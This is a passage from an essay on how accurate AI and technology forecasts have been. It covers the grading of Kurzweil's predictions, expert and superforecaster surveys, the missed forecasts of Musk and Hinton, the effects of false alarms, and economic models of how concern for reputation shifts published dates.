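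Splitting can also lower a score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out to be false, a grader who splits them counts four errors, and one who keeps them together counts one. So neither method consistently favours the forecaster, but a forecaster who grades his own work can choose whichever gives him the higher score in each case.

The grader's strictness made a similar difference. Armstrong first graded ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five at least partly true. Another reader would have given Kurzweil only 10–20% because that reader required every part of a prediction to be right. Armstrong would call a prediction "weakly true" if most of it was right. Individual words also made predictions harder to grade. Kurzweil seems to call a technology "common" if people can buy it, but many graders would expect to see it around them.

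Some of Kurzweil's defenders thought the volunteers didn't know enough about new technology to recognize his successes. That is possible, since Kurzweil follows the subject closely and most of the volunteers were amateurs Armstrong had found on internet forums. Only 9 of the 18 people who first volunteered for the 2009 grading did any. Armstrong did take sensible precautions, and his post on the method explains that each volunteer received the predictions in a different random order. The volunteers also had much less at stake in the result than Kurzweil, whose businesses depended partly on his reputation for foresight. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* calls scoring his predictions "a difficult and contentious exercise".

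Another futurist rates his own forecasts about as highly as Kurzweil does. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, he finds Kurzweil's predictions "essentially sound" and reports that 66% of his own forecasts from the 1990s were correct and another 22% were essentially correct, for a total of 88% compared with Kurzweil's 86%.

Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, made twenty years ahead, did much worse than his predictions for 2009, made only ten years ahead. Volunteers judged more than half of the 2019 predictions plainly false. They agreed unanimously on only five and marked all five false, including phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. His predictions about software and society did better. The one they rated most accurate was that the "human underclass" would still be an issue, which many people could have guessed. The second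 most accurate, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption but still have very little privacy, was much more impressive for 1999.

If Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 scored higher when checked in 2019, that would be only weak evidence for some readers' view that he is right about what will happen but about ten years too early. Many of his predictions stay true once they come true, so almost any technological optimist's score would rise with time. Two of his predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely, seem to have become true in 2020 because of the pandemic, so a grader who checked a year late would have marked them correct.

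None of these percentages shows whether Kurzweil is a good forecaster, because nobody knows what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored on the same statements. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, since the predictions were fairly specific. But there is no obvious way to calculate chance for a statement such as "personal computers have no moving parts". Forecasters can also raise their percentage by adding safe predictions, or by repeating one prediction for laptops, phones and supercomputers.

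The dispute extended to other futurists. Arb Research, a consultancy, scored predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky interpreted the results favourably in a 2022 post called "The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine". In "futurist predictions", the programmer Dan Luu graded a different set of futurists much more harshly.

Luu's notes show that a percentage score can reveal little about a forecaster. He gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets. Luu couldn't score Bill Gates and his colleagues at Microsoft because they were too vague about dates, but he credited them with "uncanny accuracy" about which technologies would matter. Gates would probably be a better adviser on technology than Caplan, though Caplan would probably be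 better at judging whether a particular date is too early.

### Short-range forecasts: the 2016 survey

Short-term forecasting questions avoid some of these problems because their wording is usually fixed in advance and an auditor can grade the forecasts within a few years. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as writing simple programs or folding laundry. Levermore (2023) checked their forecasts six and a half years later in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*. He roughly estimated that the researchers had expected AI to be able to do about nine of the tasks by then, and he judged that it could do ten.

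The experts' Brier score was 0.19, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. Levermore also rescored the forecasts as if the experts had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to arrive 1.5 times as fast. Either change worsened the score to about 0.26 or 0.27. When he shuffled the forecasts so that each milestone received another's date, the score was 0.31. The experts were therefore about right on the overall pace and had some idea of the order.

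However, the experts did only slightly better than someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each of the 32 a 30% chance. That person would have scored 0.215, and the experts' knowledge of which tasks were easier improved on this by about 0.025. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, because 30% is close to what actually happened and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down made their forecasts somewhat less accurate. But getting the total right is a modest achievement if they were too early on some tasks and too late on others. AI could write a basic sorting program by 2021, when the experts had expected this by 2026, but in 2023 it still couldn't fold laundry as well as the best humans, which they had expected by about 2021.

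Levermore graded the milestones alone and warned that some of his judgements were subjective. The survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. He could count only what laboratories had shown in public, so he thought he had probably missed some successes. His 90% range for the number of milestones reached was 7 to 15. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, found the 2016 survey strikingly accurate at first but less convincing in light of a second survey of AI researchers.

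### The year that revenue doubled the forecast

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Many respondents were fairly junior AI professionals, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. If people with short timelines systematically exaggerate progress, this group's forecasts should have been too high.

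| Question, for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
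| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were too high on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 also overestimated scores on that test and slightly underestimated revenue. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, some forecasters had reasoned that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because such scores would attract scrutiny.

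The revenue forecast was the biggest miss. The survey caused part of the error by giving a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was out of date for OpenAI; the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If forecasters expected revenue to grow to about 3.4 times the starting figure, the correct one would have led them to roughly $22 billion, reducing the error by about 40%. The rest of the error came from revenue growing almost fivefold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

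Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Epoch AI treats the 30% as an underestimate, but events given a 30% chance should happen fairly often, so this is weak evidence against the forecasters. OpenAI also sets its own risk levels, so the question was partly about what the company would be willing to admit.

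These forecasters volunteered through a newsletter and social media, and they forecast only one year. Still, they were mostly right about the benchmarks, underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would worry, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with short timelines are simply overexcited.

### Superforecasters and the record of failure

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from people who were much less excited about AI. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast global catastrophes and the technologies that might cause them. They worked in teams and could win prizes for good arguments. Hadshar reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that the median date for an "advanced AI" system was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. The system had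 to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game.

The tournament's forecasters underestimated the pace of change on at least two shorter-term questions. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school students. They also underestimated how much companies would spend on training a single AI system. When Hadshar put some of the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model of AI timelines, the result was only about a 3% chance that the computing power for transformative AI would be attainable by 2030. Assuming higher spending on training would raise that estimate.

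Some of the tournament's answers also contradicted each other, which an auditor can check without waiting for the outcome. In a follow-up survey, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, when the question described this as "transformative AI". They gave only 3% when a question asked about growth of that size by 2100 without mentioning AI. Any such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. AI experts' answers were further apart, at 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. When forecasters' answers are this inconsistent, their median dates for AGI should be given wide error bars.

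Teams that argued for later AGI dates wrote that AI forecasting had a poor track record, that Kurzweil and others had been wrong, and that Metaculus tended to be too optimistic about AI. It was reasonable to learn from this history, but it consists largely of public statements by enthusiasts, and no predicted AGI date could yet have been proved too late. A forecaster who corrects for every recorded error will therefore tend to predict later dates, even if people who made no public predictions expected AGI too late.

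In 2026 the institute wrote that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress. Todd had found that superforecasters and the public made the same error over the previous 18 months. AI forecasts have therefore been wrong in both directions. Many of the dates given by the pioneers and Kurzweil were too early, while several given by careful panels in the 2020s were too late. This difference may reflect who was forecasting as much as how forecasting has changed.

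### From near questions to AGI dates

Accuracy on short-term questions would matter much more if it predicted accuracy on AGI dates. There is some evidence that people who forecast well on one topic also forecast well on others, so a good record of forecasting benchmark results a year ahead should be some evidence of skill at forecasting AGI. But Levermore found no evidence either way on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that superforecasters' advantage extends to technology or to distant events.

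Epoch AI used the AI Digest survey to make one of the few direct comparisons between forecasters with different timelines. It divided them into those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later. The first group tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the second group's slight lead could easily be chance. A year of results therefore provided almost no evidence about which group's timeline was more reasonable.

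This could happen even if one group's AGI dates are far better, because two people can agree on next year's test scores but disagree about what the scores mean. According to Epoch AI, this is the main difference between Lifland, whose median was in the early 2030s at the time, and Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades. Benchmark tasks tend to be tidy and easy to check, so Erdil could predict every score correctly and still think that AI has made no progress on the hardest parts of human work.

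Long-range answers are also sensitive to wording, even when the forecasters do fairly well on near milestones, as the experts in the 2016 survey did. When AI Impacts asked them when there would be a 50% chance of AI that outperforms people at every task, the median answer was 40 years. When it asked for the probability of such AI within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. An auditor in 2056 could therefore report either that these experts had thought such AI about as likely as not by then or that they had thought it fairly unlikely.

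Errors in short-term forecasts are most informative when the forecaster's timeline depends on the thing they got wrong. Training costs are a good example, because Cotra's model uses them to calculate when transformative AI becomes affordable. The olympiad medal is a less clear case, since a superforecaster could have been surprised by it and still think that mathematics is one of the easier things for AI to master. Revenue may be better evidence than either, because customers pay for work that AI does. Even the AI Digest's forecasters, who were more optimistic than most, underestimated AI revenue in 2025.

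## What a miss costs, and how the fear of it changes forecasts

Armstrong's volunteers rated Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 poorly, but he is still one of the world's best-known futurists. Like him, people who miss a date often lose very little, and any harm may fall on someone who believed the forecast or a colleague who never made one. Still, forecasters who fear that a miss will hurt their reputation may publish a different date from the one they believe.

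### Do audiences punish misses?

The most thorough evidence comes from politics. Over two decades, Tetlock asked people whose work included commenting or advising on politics and economics to put probabilities on future events. *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007) reports that he recruited 284 experts and had 82,361 forecasts by 2003. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) puts the number of forecasts at about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since many questions had three possible outcomes, such as inflation rising, falling or staying the same.

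The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. He used "hedgehogs" for experts who explained most things with one big idea and "foxes" for those who drew on many sources and doubted themselves more. The foxes were more accurate, though they didn't beat simple statistical models either.

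In *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand quotes a passage from Tetlock saying that experts "in demand" were more overconfident than colleagues who worked out of the limelight. Attention may make people overconfident, or confident people may attract attention. The second is plausible, because a hedgehog with a clear message makes better television than a fox who keeps adding qualifications. The participants were anonymous, so the famous ones couldn't win publicity with a bold answer, and their overconfidence was probably a habit by then.

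Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2005) that Tetlock had selected hard questions, which made experts look more ignorant than they are. This objection is a fair reason not to conclude that expertise is worthless, but it matters less for the comparison between famous and obscure experts, who faced the same kinds of question.

Tetlock also studied what experts did after a miss. Suppose an expert is 75% sure of a theory, and says in advance that an event has an 80% chance of happening if the theory is right and a 20% chance if a rival theory is right. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence in the theory should fall to 43%. Tetlock used this kind of calculation as his benchmark, and many experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds less than it required. According to Menand's summary, as quoted by Big Think, they said they were only off on timing, something improbable had intervened,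 or they had almost been right.

"Only off on timing" makes little sense as a defence of an AI timeline, since the timing is the forecast, but it can be a reasonable defence of the theory behind the timeline. Someone who predicted in 2020 that larger language models would learn to program, and named a date two years too early, understood more than someone who thought it would never happen. But forecasters can use this defence after any missed date, so those who do should be able to say how late the event could be before the theory itself was in doubt.

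Audiences seem to let experts get away with this. In a reply to Gardner and Tetlock, the economist Robin Hanson reported that a large media firm in Washington had abandoned a project to collect pundits' track records, supposedly because readers weren't interested. He thinks people want other things from pundits, such as an association with someone impressive or a clever opinion to repeat, and accuracy adds little to either. Managers may prefer an overconfident deadline because it makes a team work harder. If Hanson is right, better records won't make forecasters more careful unless people also think less of those whose records are bad.

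Some audiences have a better reason to tolerate misses. Tschoegl, who forecast the Japanese economy for a bank, found that his clients consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the average. He and Armstrong suggest that such a client could talk to four foxes, one optimistic hedgehog and one pessimistic hedgehog. The hedgehogs will often be wrong, but if they moved towards the consensus to avoid embarrassment, the client would have no reason to call them. For the same reason, a government planning for AI might reasonably keep listening to someone whose dates are usually too early.

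### Musk's cars and Hinton's radiologists

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has repeatedly missed his public forecasts for self-driving cars. In late 2015 he expected fully self-driving cars in about two years. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and in January 2022 he said he would be "shocked" if Tesla's cars didn't become safer than human drivers that year. In July 2023 he called himself "the boy who cried FSD" (Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for the product), then predicted success by the end of the year. Tesla started a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, using a small number of cars with an employee in each to supervise.

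It is hard to show that these misses hurt Musk. Tesla's market value rose from about $35 billion at the end of 2016 to more than $1 trillion in October 2021. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit by shareholders who said he had misled them about self-driving. The share price depends on much more than his forecasts, and investors might have paid even more for a company whose dates they could trust. The clearest losers are customers, some of whom paid as much as $15,000 for Full Self-Driving because they believed their cars would soon fully drive themselves.

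Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten. Five years later, radiologists were still in demand. In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

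Tetlock describes the defense about timing, in which forecasters say that what they predicted will still happen, only later. The defense about images is more reasonable, since the remark was about reading scans and radiologists also do other things. But the advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if AI was about to take over most of their job.

Hinton's standing doesn't seem to have suffered much. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and journalists and politicians listened when he began warning about AI in 2023. Critics do bring up his prediction about radiologists when he makes a new forecast, so he has presumably lost some credibility with some people, though I don't think anybody has measured how much.

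Medical students may have lost more than Hinton did. Sit and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 students at 19 British medical schools, and 49% said that AI made them less likely to consider a career in radiology. Hinton was one of many people making such predictions, but a student who followed his advice would have given up a well-paid career in a field that turned out to be short of staff.

The public record does not show that Musk lost far more than Hinton for his missed forecasts, although he should have if audiences punished misses in proportion to how bad they were. Musk gave a new date almost every year, often with great confidence, and had a product to sell, while Hinton made one remark and later conceded part of the mistake. Both men had achievements that mattered more to their admirers than their forecasts did, which fits Hanson's explanation.

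### Does one person's miss discredit everyone's warnings?

A forecaster who isn't punished for a miss could still harm other people who give warnings. Yudkowsky made this complaint about the title of *AI 2027*, and critics of AI safety advocates often make a broader version of it. In December 2024 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, said that advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because companies keep releasing AI systems and the world hasn't ended.

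For this to be true, people who warn about AI must have named dates, and those dates must have passed without the disaster. Audiences must have noticed and must now discount other people's warnings as a result. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all of them.

Few of the best-known warnings named a date that has passed. The 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems gave no date for a catastrophe, and neither did that year's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Hinton said in 2023 that AI might become smarter than people in five to 20 years, so nobody can fairly call his forecast overdue until 2043 has passed. OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 because it was worried about misuse such as fake news. Critics also cite that decision, but the company hadn't predicted the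 end of the world.

Some forecasts have missed. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology, which he thought could well destroy humanity, would arrive no later than 2010. He was about 20 and the forecast wasn't about AI, but he has since become one of the most prominent people warning about AI. A thorough search might find more such cases, but nobody seems to have done one.

Advocates have also proposed strict rules for AI systems that now look harmless. Some critics wrongly treat these proposals as failed predictions, since a person can want a fire inspection without expecting a fire. But someone who repeatedly asks for emergency measures against systems that cause no emergency will sound alarmist, even if they never gave a date.

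Defending advocates on the grounds that they gave no dates creates another problem. A warning without a date can never be late, and listeners have good reason to distrust predictions of a disaster that forecasters can always postpone. Even when a warning has a date, an uneventful day doesn't settle whether the warning was justified. Computers mostly kept working on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the fuss over the millennium bug had been silly, although programmers had spent years fixing the problem.

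It is also unclear how much audiences notice missed AI predictions. If they care as little about track records as Hanson thinks, they are unlikely to count the misses carefully. They may still have a vague impression of repeated false alarms, and that impression could be wrong. For example, the newspapers that reported a "delayed" doomsday in January 2026 held the AI 2027 group to a doomsday date it hadn't predicted.

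### What false weather alarms suggest

Weather warnings are the best test of whether false alarms make people stop listening, because forecasters issue thousands of them and the outcomes are soon known. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%.

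This is strong evidence that false alarms can be dangerous, but it doesn't show what the people who got hurt were thinking. Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed residents and found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to protect themselves. But a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict what its residents believed the rate to be. People may react to false alarms without keeping count of them, or those counties may differ in some other way that neither study measured.

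LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment, so differences between places could not explain their results. Participants used temperature forecasts and advice from a computer to decide, over many simulated nights, whether to pay for salting a town's roads. They faced a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and it froze. Those who received the advice with the most false alarms followed it less and made worse decisions, but making false alarms slightly rarer didn't help significantly. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice.

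That last result is encouraging for anyone who publishes a probability instead of a bare date. If a forecaster says 10% and nothing happens, listeners have less reason to feel misled. But in Tschoegl's experience in Tokyo, clients ignored a forecaster who said that something was unlikely but worth thinking about. Both findings may be right, because his clients were busy people choosing what to read, while LeClerc and Joslyn's participants had to make a decision every time. A policymaker hearing about AI is probably more like the clients.

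False alarms don't always do much damage. Dow and Cutter (1998) interviewed South Carolina residents whom officials had told to evacuate for two hurricanes in 1996, the first of which largely missed them. Few said the false alarm was an important reason for what they did the second time. People could easily follow the second storm on television and see for themselves that it was a new threat.

AI differs from all these cases in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker. People in tornado country know that tornadoes exist, so they conclude from a false alarm only that one warning was wrong. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe on the scale that advocates fear, so when a predicted date passes without one, people may doubt that the danger exists. But a tornado warning comes from one official source, while AI warnings come from many people who disagree with each other, so a listener could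 stop trusting one of them without giving up on the rest.

There is very little direct evidence about AI audiences. No published study seems to have followed the same people before and after a predicted AI date passed, or compared how they then treated warnings from someone else. Opinion polls don't show an obvious loss of concern. The Pew Research Center found that 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, and 50% were in 2025. But these people may be worried about jobs or fake videos, and their concern might have risen further without the failed predictions. Researchers could test the predictions' effect fairly easily by showing some participants a list of expired AI forecasts, showing others nothing, and asking both groups how seriously they take a new warning from a different person.

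### The Lighthill report

In one well-known case, the whole field of AI suffered for overconfidence, although it had made promises rather than warnings. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field, to assess AI research. His report, which the council published in 1973, concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". The council cut its support, and serious AI research in Britain shrank to a few universities.

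Missed dates were only part of the reason. Lighthill wrote that researchers' hopes from around 1950 and 1960 were very far from being fulfilled, but the most extravagant predictions he mentioned, which scientists had sent him in letters, were for dates still in the future. They included human-scale general intelligence in the 1980s and machines that surpassed people by 2000. His strongest objection was that the number of possibilities a program has to search grows so quickly with the size of the problem that methods which worked on toy examples failed on realistic ones.

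American researchers also lost funding in the 1970s. Some of those cuts would probably have come even if nobody had promised anything, because AI depended heavily on the Pentagon and Congress had decided in 1969 that military research must have a direct military purpose. Still, people often blame the cuts on the same disappointment.

The British cuts affected people who had made no rash predictions. Most of the computer scientists in the 1972 survey expected a long wait for human-level AI, but the council didn't exempt the cautious ones. The damage wasn't permanent. In 1983 the British government started a large programme of computing research, including AI, because it feared falling behind Japan. Funders can apparently overlook many missed forecasts when they fear falling behind a competitor.

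### How the wish to look well informed changes a date

So far the penalties look small or uncertain, but forecasters may expect worse. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) worked out mathematically how concern for reputation would change a forecast. Their results apply easily to a hypothetical AI timeline.

Suppose everyone knows that the consensus date for some milestone is 2045. A forecaster has private evidence, called a signal in the model, that points to 2029. If she trusts her evidence and the consensus equally, her best estimate is halfway between them, so an honest forecast is 2037.

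She wants people to think that she has good evidence. When the milestone arrives, they will work out from her forecast what her evidence must have been and check how close it came. If they assume she is honest, they will infer from a forecast of 2037 that her signal was 2029. But she expects the milestone in 2037, so she expects them to conclude that her evidence was eight years off. She would rather they think her signal was 2037. An honest person with that signal would publish the date halfway between 2037 and 2045, so she publishes 2041.

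If the milestone arrives in 2037, her honest forecast would have been exactly right, but the audience would, perversely, have thought less of her evidence than if she had published a date four years too late.

If the forecaster gives her own evidence a weight of w, the honest forecast is w × 2029 + (1 − w) × 2045. The shaded forecast uses w² in place of w. The shading is largest when w is one half, which gives a shaded forecast of 0.25 × 2029 + 0.75 × 2045 = 2041. When w is 90%, the honest forecast is between 2030 and 2031 and the shaded one is about 2032. Someone with perfect evidence, or with no consensus to compare herself to, has no reason to shade.

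She can gain from this only while the audience believes that she is honest. Once people expect shading, they will correct for it, and she will want to shade again. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that no forecast can then reveal exactly what she knows. In one stable outcome, she says only whether she expects the milestone earlier or later than the consensus. If the uncertainty around 2045 has a standard deviation of ten years, the audience should take "earlier" to mean about 2039 on average. The audience could not distinguish a forecaster with evidence for 2029 from one with evidence for 2044, because both would say "earlier".

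That resembles a lot of public talk about AI, in which people say that AGI is coming "soon" or "sooner than most people think". Vague speakers may have other motives or no date in mind. But the model shows that someone who has a precise estimate and wants to be thought accurate can still be better off keeping the statement vague.

The problem disappears if the audience commits in advance to judge the forecast only by how far it is from the outcome. The forecaster then does best by publishing 2037. Her incentive to shade the date comes from the audience trying to infer the evidence behind her forecast.

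### Why prizes and publicity have the opposite effect

Forecasters also compete for attention, which goes mostly to whoever comes closest. Ottaviani and Sørensen model this as a contest with very many entrants, in which the closest forecast wins and everyone who made that forecast shares the prize. The forecaster's chance of being right is highest at 2037. Choosing a date slightly earlier than 2037 hardly reduces that chance, but it takes her further from the crowd around 2045, so she would share the prize with fewer people.

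If all her rivals were honest, her best entry would be 2029, which ignores the consensus entirely. When everyone reasons this way, her rivals' entries spread out too, and she has less to gain from an extreme date. In equilibrium, each entrant gives their own evidence a weight of about 62% instead of 50%, and she publishes 2035.

| The forecaster's situation | Weight on her own evidence | Date she publishes |
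|---|---|---|
| Honest | 50% | 2037 |
| Wants to look well informed, and people think she is honest | 25% | 2041 |
| In a contest against honest rivals | 100% | 2029 |
| In a contest where everyone exaggerates | 62% | 2035 |

Readers could infer what a forecaster believes if they knew which of these situations applied, but they usually don't. A published date of 2041 could come from an honest forecaster who believes 2041, a cautious one who believes 2037, or a contestant who believes roughly 2042.

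Exaggeration does less harm to an average than to a single forecast. Suppose many forecasters have independent evidence and the true date is 2035. With the same weights as before, honest forecasts would average 2040, because each person leans halfway towards the consensus. The exaggerated contest forecasts would average about 2039, slightly closer to the true date, and the shaded ones between 2042 and 2043. Readers of a forecasting platform might therefore benefit from some exaggeration. However, AI forecasters' evidence is far from independent, because they mostly read the same papers and look at the same charts.

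Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) modelled forecasters whose employers reward them for both accuracy and publicity, and found that these forecasters would publish different forecasts even if they all had the same information. When there are many forecasters and only the winner gets a prize, the spread of their forecasts matches the probabilities they all believe. If they all thought that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in 2029, about 10% of them would name 2029, and an outsider would mistake the spread of forecasts for disagreement.

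Laster and colleagues then compared economic forecasters in different kinds of business. Those at independent forecasting firms, who presumably had the most to gain from publicity, strayed furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial companies stayed closer to it. The theory predicts this pattern, but the evidence is indirect, since bold people may prefer to work for themselves.

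Other studies of economists and financial analysts mostly point to exaggeration as well, particularly in analysts' forecasts of company earnings. If the consensus forecast for economic growth is 2% and people who predict 4% tend to be too high, they are giving too much weight to their own evidence. However, the economists Keane and Runkle argue that the statistical tests are weaker than they look, because one unexpected event can make all the forecasters wrong at once.

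Concern for reputation can also lead forecasters to exaggerate. The shading in the first example depends on the forecaster knowing no more about her own ability than the audience does. A forecaster who knows she is good wants to prove it, and she can claim talent by making an extreme forecast, because people with good evidence depart from the consensus more often. One study that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite found that older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus than younger ones, perhaps because they had learned how good they were or had less to lose.

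A bias toward bold forecasts seems the more likely distortion for distant AI dates, because the audience may wait decades before it can check the forecaster's evidence against the outcome. In the meantime, a bold date is one of the few visible signs of special knowledge. A junior researcher with no reputation yet may feel more pressure to avoid bold dates. Readers therefore can't use the theory to correct every published date by moving it later or earlier by a fixed amount.

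It also leaves out people who want to change what happens, because Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that forecasters don't care what anyone does with the forecast. A later survey of the field, *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), includes bias as a separate motive. A company head raising money or an advocate seeking regulation may have a reason other than looking clever to name an early date.

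### Would anonymity help?

If concern for reputation distorts forecasts, forecasters should be more honest when their names are withheld. The Livingston Survey of economic forecasters, which began in 1946, doesn't disclose who made which forecast, and neither does the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The economist Dean Croushore explained in 1993 that anonymity lets forecasters say what they believe without fearing the consequences of a mistake.

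Anonymity may not do much to make forecasts more honest. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, a 1997 analysis by Tom Stark found that forecasters in the anonymous Survey of Professional Forecasters seemed to face incentives similar to those in surveys that print forecasters' names. The likely reason is that these economists already sell forecasts to clients, and few will prepare a second, more honest set for a survey that doesn't pay them, so the forecasts they submit are already distorted.

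Most AI researchers who answer anonymous surveys have never published a timeline, so they have no public forecast to be consistent with. Their answers may be more honest for that reason, but also less considered. The later dates that AI Impacts found in surveys could mean that publicity rewards early dates, or that people who believe in early dates are keener to speak publicly. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to collect a public and an anonymous forecast from the same people at the same time, with the same definition of AGI.

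## Reasons for keeping an estimate private

Some people who think about AI timelines keep their estimates private, or say they have never made one. Their reasons vary a lot in quality, and most would justify withholding only part of an estimate: the date, the probability or the reasoning behind it.

### Numbers worse than hunches

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity". He had avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities because he feared the numbers would be "stupider than my intuitions", and he had never tried to make himself produce a median year. He also thought dates could harm the people who heard them, because in his experience AGI timelines are bad for mental health and other people seemed even more vulnerable than he was.

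Yudkowsky's main example of a bad estimate is the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 projection of human-level AI for around 2010. Moravec extended a graph of computing power to the point where it matched his estimate for the human brain, ten trillion operations per second. He was nearly right about the hardware, since supercomputers reached that speed in 2008. But Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a builder with that knowledge would need. Moravec could graph only the first, and ignorance of either of the others was enough to make the date wrong.

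This is a good argument against Moravec's method, but it doesn't show that an unstated intuition is any better. Tetlock could discover that his experts were overconfident only because they had given him numbers. Nobody can test an unstated intuition that way, including the person who has it. Yudkowsky partly concedes the point when he accepts that his plans must give more weight to some futures than others. He therefore has an implied forecast, whether or not he examines it.

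Yudkowsky's worry about mental health is harder to answer, because a correct date can upset people as much as a wrong one. But people also choose careers and decide whether to have children partly on what they expect from AI, and some of them would rather be upset than uninformed. Withholding the date didn't protect anxious readers much in this case, because Yudkowsky went on to admit that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". They still got most of the bad news, without the detail.

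### Drawing in competitors

People who expect AGI soon may fear that saying so will make it come sooner. One participant in the discussion under Yudkowsky's December 2025 post, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, recalled a confidential talk from 2018. The hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that listeners keep this secret. They feared other actors would conclude that AI was important to get involved with, "but not that the risk was high". Outsiders can't check this account, because it is one person's memory, seven years later, of speakers the participant wouldn't name.

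It is reasonable to fear that publishing a short timeline will encourage AI development more than caution. Saying "AGI may be ten years away" is quick and makes AI sound like a good investment, while explaining why AGI might be dangerous takes much longer. The reception of *AI 2027* gives this fear some support. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said in an interview that he had read it, and one critic complained that readers had mostly taken it as a warning about competition with China rather than about unsafe AI, though nobody seems to have surveyed the readers.

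Keeping an estimate private helps only until competitors would have noticed the technology's potential anyway. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, wrote in 2022 that worries about speaking openly had been common among effective altruists five years earlier, but that the mood had since changed. ChatGPT's release at the end of that year drew wide attention to the technology. If the speakers in 2018 delayed any competitors, they probably did so by only a few years. They also kept their view from officials and safety researchers who could have used those years to prepare. The public heard early dates mainly from people building AI, who had good reason to stress AI's promise more than its risks.

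### Giving away the recipe

A forecaster may expect AGI soon because of a technical idea that other people haven't had. In a 2019 discussion of timelines, a MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity gave the example of someone who thinks two technologies would work well together. Publishing that reasoning might prompt somebody to try combining them. The employee compared this to physicists discussing in public whether nuclear weapons were possible.

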